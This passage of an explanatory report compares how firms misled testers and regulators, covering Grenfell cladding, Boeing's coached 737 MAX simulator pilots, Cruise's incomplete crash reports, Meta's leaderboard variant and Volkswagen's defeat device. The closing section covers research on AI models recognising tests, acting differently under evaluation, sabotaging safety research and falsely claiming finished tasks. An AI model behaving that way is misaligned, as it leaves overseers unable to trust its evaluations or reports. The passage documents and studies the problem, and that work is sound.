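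Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, made a similar mistake with RS5000. Its assessor asked whether the certificate should cover only the tested wall, but LABC issued one with wording from Celotex that implied general approval.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was responsible for checking the organisations that tested and certified cladding, but it also got most of its income from fees paid by the bodies it accredited. It has a record of observing only one of BRE's large-scale cladding tests between 2008 and 2016, and that was in 2016. It assessed the BBA's cladding certification once in that period. When it reviewed the BBA after the fire, the lead assessor was a former BBA employee, and he and his colleagues did not notice that Arconic's fire data covered only riveted panels. UKAS accepted that its systems needed improvement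 and said it had changed them.

The National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private building inspector in England and Wales, suspected that Celotex had over-engineered its test, and by early 2015 it was refusing to accept the result. Yet in July 2016 it issued guidance allowing both RS5000 and K15 in some common types of wall, without even a paper assessment. It had earlier delayed action on K15, and one of its managers eventually accepted that customers' likely reaction was one reason.

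The government knew about part of the problem. In July 2014 Brian Martin, an official in the housing department, warned NHBC that people were using plastic foam in cladding because they wrongly thought it was of limited combustibility. A year later NHBC asked him whether cladding panels also had to be of limited combustibility, and he said he could not give a formal view. The International Bar Association's *Grenfell report* says ministers were trying to cut regulation and resisted repeated calls from the fire sector to amend inadequate safety rules.

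### Reforms and the criminal investigation up to 2026

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres in England, so foam could no longer qualify for use on those buildings by passing a large-scale test. UKAS has changed its contracts so that confidentiality no longer prevents it from disclosing fraud or a danger to people.

The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator issue product certificates and include the supporting test results in them. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history. This rule would have required Arconic to hand over the cassette result and Kingspan its four failures. It would not have revealed Celotex's boards unless somebody had compared the report with the rig or the photographs.

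Reform of product testing was still under way in 2026. The government published a white paper on construction products early in the year, according to the Glass and Glazing Federation's *Why you can't afford to ignore construction product reform* (2026). In July the federation, a trade body, was telling firms to prepare for the next phase, as *GGF encourages businesses to prepare for the next phase* (2026) reported. In December the government launched an independent review of whether its building safety reforms, including the oversight of construction products, were working, according to Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026).

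On 30 September 2026 police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Fraud is another possible charge. The police files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that prosecutors have said they will decide before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire.

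The inquiry's findings are not criminal verdicts. Prosecutors cannot simply reuse its evidence, because the Attorney General promised witnesses that their evidence to the inquiry would not be used against them in a prosecution in England. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers also expect difficulty because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex.

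## Evidence shown to safety regulators: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise

Boeing and the self-driving car company Cruise dealt directly with government agencies that could keep their products out of use, whereas the cladding manufacturers mostly misled private certifiers and customers. According to a US Senate committee, Boeing staff coached government pilots in a July 2019 test of how fast pilots react to a fault in the 737 MAX airliner. In October 2023, Cruise did not initially tell its regulators that one of its driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

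### MCAS and the four-second assumption

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews could not counteract it effectively.

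Boeing assumed that if a stabiliser started moving by itself, a pilot would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within four seconds. The US Senate Commerce Committee's December 2020 report, *Aviation Safety Oversight*, noted that Boeing expected pilots to make the correction from memory, while many US airlines had them follow a written checklist.

Pilots had also learned little about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, to remove all mention of MCAS from the flight manual and training, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. That November he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he reminded an FAA employee that they had agreed to delete MCAS from a draft report on pilot training. A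 jury acquitted him of fraud charges in 2022.

### The simulator session of July 2019

The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash and began examining whether Boeing could make it safe. One simulator test was meant to determine whether pilots could react quickly to the faulty software, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020).

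Two FAA pilots took part. One came from the office that certifies aircraft designs. The other, from a group that evaluates how crews will operate an aircraft, joined only because a second certification pilot was unavailable. An FAA safety inspector told the committee that Boeing officials at the exercise said just before it began, "remember, get right on that pickle switch". This switch moves the stabiliser electrically, so a pilot can use it to counter MCAS. The certification pilot reacted in about four seconds and the other pilot in about 16.

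The prompt mattered because a pilot whose aircraft suddenly dives has to work out what is wrong before responding, and Boeing had just told these two pilots what to do. Such coaching undermines a test of whether four seconds is a realistic reaction time. It would be harmless in a test of whether the aircraft can recover when the pilot acts after exactly four seconds, because that test sets the delay in advance.

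Officials in the evaluation group also encouraged the inspector to run informal tests. During simulator training, the inspector simulated a runaway stabiliser for three randomly selected flight crews. They took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft. The simulator represented an older 737 without MCAS, so a real MCAS fault might have been harder to handle.

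Three crews are a small sample, but their results are hard to reconcile with an assumption that should hold for nearly every pilot. If 95% of crews could react within four seconds, the chance that three random crews would all take longer would be one in 8,000 (0.05³). If only half could, the chance would be one in eight.

### The committee's finding and the replies

The committee concluded that FAA and Boeing officials had set a "pre-determined outcome" for the official session, which was to reaffirm the four-second assumption. It found that Boeing had violated testing protocol by coaching the pilots and that FAA certification pilots were complicit.

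Boeing said it took the findings seriously and was still reviewing the report, but it did not respond directly to the coaching allegation (AIN, *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing Over Max Recertification*, 2020). The FAA said the report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" and defended its review of the aircraft as thorough (DW, *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*, 2020).

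The allegation has some support beyond the inspector's account, because a second FAA employee independently confirmed the details and results of the session. The committee also questioned a third employee, whom it understood to be the slower pilot, but a Transportation Department lawyer would not let the employee answer. The committee dated the session to July 2019 in one place and to more than a year after the second crash in another. July 2019 is probably right, because on 7 August that year the inspector emailed colleagues about the follow-up tests.

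The committee's finding justifies calling the session rigged, though the evidence is much weaker than the emails and test records in the Grenfell case. The coaching failed to produce the result Boeing wanted, since one pilot took four times as long as the company had assumed. The committee did not establish how the FAA used the results. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after software changes and with additional pilot training. One flawed session does not show that the modified aircraft was unsafe.

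### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour, causing severe injuries.

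Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents.

They found that at 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues about the dragging, and that senior leaders were discussing it by about 6:30. By then staff also had the full video, which lasted 45 seconds and combined nine camera views. The leaders decided not to correct the company's earlier public statement. Press staff were still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, and showing them a video that ended before the dragging. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no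 obligation to share anything with the press".

### What each authority saw and heard

Cruise planned instead to play officials the full video and answer their questions, which employees described as letting the video "speak for itself". Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it.

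The next table follows Quinn Emanuel's account of the briefings on 3 October and what came after them.

| Authority | Video | What Cruise told it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Did not mention the dragging |
| NHTSA | Full video, but the end did not play; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Did not mention the dragging in the meeting or in its first two written reports |
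| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October | Did not mention the dragging |
| California Public Utilities Commission | None; Cruise supplied the full video on 19 October | Did not mention the dragging by phone; later described the attempt to pull over, but not the dragging |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played several times without problems | Confirmed the movement when officials asked |

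Cruise knew that NHTSA had missed the crucial part of the video. One of its lawyers wrote after the meeting that the video had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again". At 7 miles per hour a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so a short interruption could have hidden most of the dragging.

The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played the full version, though one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video on 13 October, an official reportedly said it was not the one they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". This suggests that Cruise had played at least part of the full video, though it does not show that the DMV saw the end.

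Accounts of the phone call with the Public Utilities Commission also conflict. Cruise's employee said he had offered to show the video, and internal messages from later that month support him. The commission's analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer.

### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's rules required a written description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day. A Cruise paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it to several people, including the deputy general counsel, for approval. Their edits included changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody raised the dragging. Some employees later said they thought the rule covered only the collision, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for post-crash details.

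The ten-day report contained the same account and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates on the crash and the pedestrian's condition, and misunderstood a reply that was only about the pedestrian's condition. Cruise disclosed the second movement in its third report, on 3 November, after the story had become public and GM had urged it to do so.

### Penalties and the federal agreement

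The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It was concerned about how the cars would respond to pedestrians, and it said that Cruise's silence about the second movement had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. The DMV had learned of that movement from another agency. Cruise then paused its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000, but its president immediately raised the offer when a judge asked at a hearing why Cruise should pay less than $112,500, Local News Matters reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent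 Investigation* (2024). As a result, much of the public record comes from an inquiry that Cruise paid for. SFist also reported that Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Two months later Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It was charged with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation" and accepted responsibility, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A three-year deferred prosecution agreement also requires Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually, and prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

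### Did Cruise mean to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel had concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a basic misunderstanding of what a company owes its regulators. The strongest evidence for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials, who could easily have told other agencies. Cruise would be very unlikely to have done either if it had planned to hide the dragging.

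But employees told Quinn Emanuel's lawyers they had heard that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved and had said something like "we dodged a bullet". The firm argued that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier plan to deceive. That is true, but if these second-hand accounts are accurate, somebody at Cruise realised that the DMV had missed the dragging and chose not to correct the mistake.

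The lawyers who conducted the inquiry represented Cruise and GM, and they did not interview any regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's.

Cruise's later admission is compatible with much of the inquiry's conclusion because the two concern different acts. In a blog post accepting the inquiry's report, Cruise described the finding on intent as applying to its "oral briefings on October 3", whereas the criminal charge concerned Cruise's own written report. The admission supports treating that written report as a proven attempt to improperly influence an investigation, even though the paralegal who drafted it apparently did not know about the dragging and the Justice Department's announcement does not identify who had the intent. The record clearly shows that Cruise failed to volunteer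 a crucial fact in the oral briefings, but whether anyone meant to deceive remains disputed.

### The duty to volunteer unfavourable facts

A California Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose such facts even if nobody asked. Cruise's senior director of federal affairs disagreed, arguing that NHTSA could have asked questions and that his colleagues had gone beyond what the rules required.

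His argument has some merit, since a complete video is better evidence than a company's summary of it. The city officials noticed the second movement and asked about it unprompted, but they had a working video and watched it as many as six times. At the DMV meeting the connection was poor, and some officials reportedly looked away in shock. Regulators can ask only about what they have noticed or have reason to suspect, and Cruise could have explained the dragging in one sentence.

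The rules for the NHTSA reports stated the duty explicitly. The two California agencies also penalised Cruise for withholding information, so a company cannot safely assume it must disclose only what a regulator requests. Some AI developers are now also legally required to report truthfully.

Boeing's conduct would have been harder to detect from the records than Cruise's. Cruise's car had recorded what happened, so anyone who watched the whole video could correct the company's account. Boeing's coaching changed how the pilots behaved in the simulator, so even a complete and accurate list of their reaction times would have been misleading unless the regulator also knew what Boeing's staff had said beforehand.

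Telling the FAA would not have solved the problem either, because FAA pilots were in the simulator and, in the committee's view, some were complicit. The information came out because an FAA inspector went to Congress. Days after the committee published its findings, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law. It included key parts of a bill that would create a whistleblower ombudsman at the FAA and let a renamed office investigate retaliation. A year later the committee's staff were still examining how the FAA was carrying out the Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

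## Meta's Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operator was called LMArena in 2025 and renamed itself Arena in January 2026. The rankings have no official standing, but buyers and investors pay attention to them. In April 2025, Meta promoted a new model, Llama 4 Maverick, using a score from a different version of the model.

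### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a prompt (a question or request), reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls each contest a battle. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so the site fits a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

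P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The method can compare two models even if no battle has paired them, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The site then converts the strengths into chess-style scores. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

The score measures what voters like, and they may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one. Voters' interests are also unusual. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

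A high place on the leaderboard is valuable because people were using the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Software developers also consult such rankings when they choose a model. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, was bringing in $100 million a year from its paid evaluation service by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena sells evaluations to the AI developers whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest much like that of the company that tested the Grenfell cladding products.

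### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Maverick, a model anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and said in the same sentence that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard. That score ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed fine print describing the experimental version, which Meta had not released, as "optimized for conversationality".

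LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reviewer who read the battles was baffled that voters kept preferring the model's wordy and often incorrect answers.

LMArena also tested the version released to the public, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between scores were small, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. But anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different version from the one that held that rank.

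A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to tighten its policies.

Meta put the word "experimental" next to the score, which was more than Celotex had disclosed about its specially built test wall. The announcement was still misleading because it supported a claim about Maverick's value for money with the performance of a version that customers could not use.

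### What insiders said later

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If so, each published score could have been accurate for some version, but no single model would have achieved them all. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

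LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, though he has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark strongly supports the accusation, but it is not an admission by the people who ran the tests.

In an anonymous post, someone claiming to be a former Meta employee made a more serious allegation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that this was "simply not true" and blamed uneven quality on software that still needed stabilising. The allegation remains unverified. It is well established that Meta used a special version, but whether it meant to deceive anyone is still disputed.

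### The 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of April 2025. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because LMArena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters unusually rarely. Their data covered about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

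LMArena allowed companies to test unreleased models under anonymous labels. To identify these companies, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image tasks brought the company's total to 43.

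Models sometimes give wrong answers about who made them, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count of 27 variants. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Companies saw the private results and could choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants. This suggests the existing rules were unclear, and a small developer could easily have missed the opportunity.

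### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a company submits 27 versions that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, the highest of N scores will on average exceed the true value by about

s × Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375) / (N + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. For 27 versions the probability is 0.977, which gives almost exactly two standard errors.

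The size of s depends on the number of votes, n. In evenly matched battles, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n, or 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Each percentage point corresponds to about seven points of score, so s is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and six after 3,000. The next table shows how much the best score would overstate the true score on average.

| Equally good versions tested | Excess in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
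|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena itself estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. It noted that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. But if the site pools old and new votes, 2,000 new votes would only reduce a 13-point excess to about eight (13 × 3,000/5,000).

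Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, though they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena fairly objected that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. LMArena correctly noted that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not indicate any difference in quality. But this also supports the researchers' argument, because a company that published only the higher score would have gained places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

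LMArena also argued that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 1,000 votes. The winner would then score about 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points would reflect a real advantage with voters, and 11 would reflect luck. But users benefit from the 35 points only if the company releases the winning version. If it releases a version that voters would rate as average, all 46 points are misleading.

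Maverick more likely fell from second to 32nd because Meta had tuned the experimental version to voters' tastes than through luck alone.

### Unequal access and contamination

Companies also receive prompts from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, but no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

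LMArena also objected that the paper put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's figure for fully open-source models is 8.9% of the data, and adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

The paper also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' prompts change over time. In one simulation with four models, one model usually lost to a rival on one kind of task but usually beat it on another. Retiring that model before the second kind of task became common changed the order of all four.

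Access to prompts matters because it can lead to contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Fixed questions posted on the internet can easily end up there, even by accident. A live site was supposed to avoid this by collecting new prompts, but 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

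To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of data from the leaderboard. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Leaderboard data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard against a Llama model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
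| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled with no improvement on the exam. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result did not apply to the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlated 98.6% with the site's rankings. That correlation might weaken once developers train for the test, so the gain on the live site could be smaller. The experiment shows that a developer could exploit this kind of data, but not that any company did.

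### Arena's rules by late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The next table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no published limit |
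| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | No such commitment |
| Show voters the models with the most uncertain scores | Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena has therefore kept the practice that the researchers most wanted to end, but it now labels a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. It also will not stop a test of a public model after the test has begun, so a developer cannot withdraw from one that is going badly.

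Under another rule, a developer that wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule would have prevented Meta from keeping second place with a version of Maverick it did not release. Arena does not require this confirmation for ordinary private tests, where it relies on new votes to correct the score.

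Arena has become less specific about sharing data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promised only "portions" of the data, as does the October version.

### Developers' own scores

Many benchmark scores come from developers, who also choose the test set-up. In 2025 the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025) argued that OpenAI had changed the test in a way that might be justifiable but made comparisons with other models meaningless.

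A similar dispute followed Meta's release of Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. Meta reported that the model beat its OpenAI and Anthropic rivals on SWE-Marathon, a software engineering benchmark. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's report *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026), the model then failed when the testing group BridgeMind asked it to build an animated lava lamp, and critics accused Meta of tuning it to benchmark questions. One failed task is very weak evidence of that. The different tools used in the benchmark comparison are a better reason for caution. OpenAI's models ran with Codex and Anthropic's with Claude Code, so some of Muse Wonder's lead may come from the tools.

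IT之家 reported that AI developers found in 2026 that their models could score highly on a benchmark by satisfying its rules without having the ability it was meant to measure. Arena argued in October 2026 that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. It has added a leaderboard for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), which checks, among other things, whether models falsely claim to have finished a task.

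## Systems that behave differently under test: Volkswagen cars and AI models

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. The laboratory's readings were accurate, but the cars behaved differently on the road. AI developers now face a related problem, because many of their models can detect when they are probably being tested and may act differently because of it.

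### How the cars recognised a test

US regulators measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers. A driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds so that results for different cars are comparable. The pattern is public, and a car on rollers behaves unlike a car on a road, since its wheels can turn for the equivalent of several miles while nobody turns the steering wheel.

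In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how the software detected a test. It tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the engine ran on settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, the rollers used for testing. Otherwise, it ran on a "road calibration".

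The two calibrations differed in how they treated nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Some cars caught these gases in a trap, which the engine had to clean regularly by burning extra fuel. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust. Running either system less saves fuel or urea solution but releases more pollution. The cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The notice covered 482,000 cars with 2-litre engines sold in the United States, as MotorwayAmerica's *EPA charges Volkswagen with diesel engine emissions controls violations* reported.

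### Measurements on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

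Three cars are too few to describe a whole market, but the BMW's results made it unlikely that the portable instruments were faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit on those roads. A fault in one type of emission control could not easily explain both Volkswagens' results, because the Jetta had a trap and the Passat used urea. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

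Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. This explanation was plausible at first, because cars do pollute more on steep hills and under hard acceleration. In December 2014 the company recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then tested updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. CARB also revealed the difference in the laboratory by slightly changing the standard test. It repeated one part of the test, and emissions rose as the cycle went on.

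CARB and the EPA told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, more than a year after the road tests, the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Both agencies opened investigations that month, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

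Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy to defraud the United States, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It also admitted that a software update it had presented to customers and regulators as an improvement made the cars better at detecting when they were being tested.

The European Union had been planning road tests before the scandal, and they became compulsory for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A tester drives the car for about 90 minutes to two hours in towns, on country roads and on motorways, with portable instruments attached to it. At first, diesel cars could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The European Union later reduced the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, and the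 remaining margin is mainly to allow for errors in the portable instruments.

These tests also leave out some real driving conditions, since the rules restrict temperature, altitude and driving style. But no two trips are identical, so a manufacturer can't tune a car to one known pattern of speeds.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers measure in its answers or internal signals. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Whether the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test is a separate property. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this property "evaluation invariance". Anthropic tells its Claude models in written guidelines that they may say they suspect a test but should behave consistently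 either way.

The simplest way to measure whether models recognize tests is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

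*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that sorting other conversations is different from recognising one's own situation. The paper compares this sorting to a program that can classify photographs as indoor or outdoor scenes. Nobody would infer that the program knows whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is sound for this experiment, but it applies less to evidence gathered while a model is itself taking a test.

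Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count how often that text mentions a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and counts can change for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, made about 30% more such comments than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, reports that Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. The clear cases came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as telling the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

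Developers can also examine signals inside the model while it works. Using this method, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. These signals are hard to interpret, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the analysis because they lack access to the model's internals.

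*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell a test from real use and its tendency to do so. The study examined both while testing whether four models, acting as research assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. The tendency matters more in an ordinary test, because nobody asks the model what it thinks is happening.

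### The results for Claude Mythos 5.2

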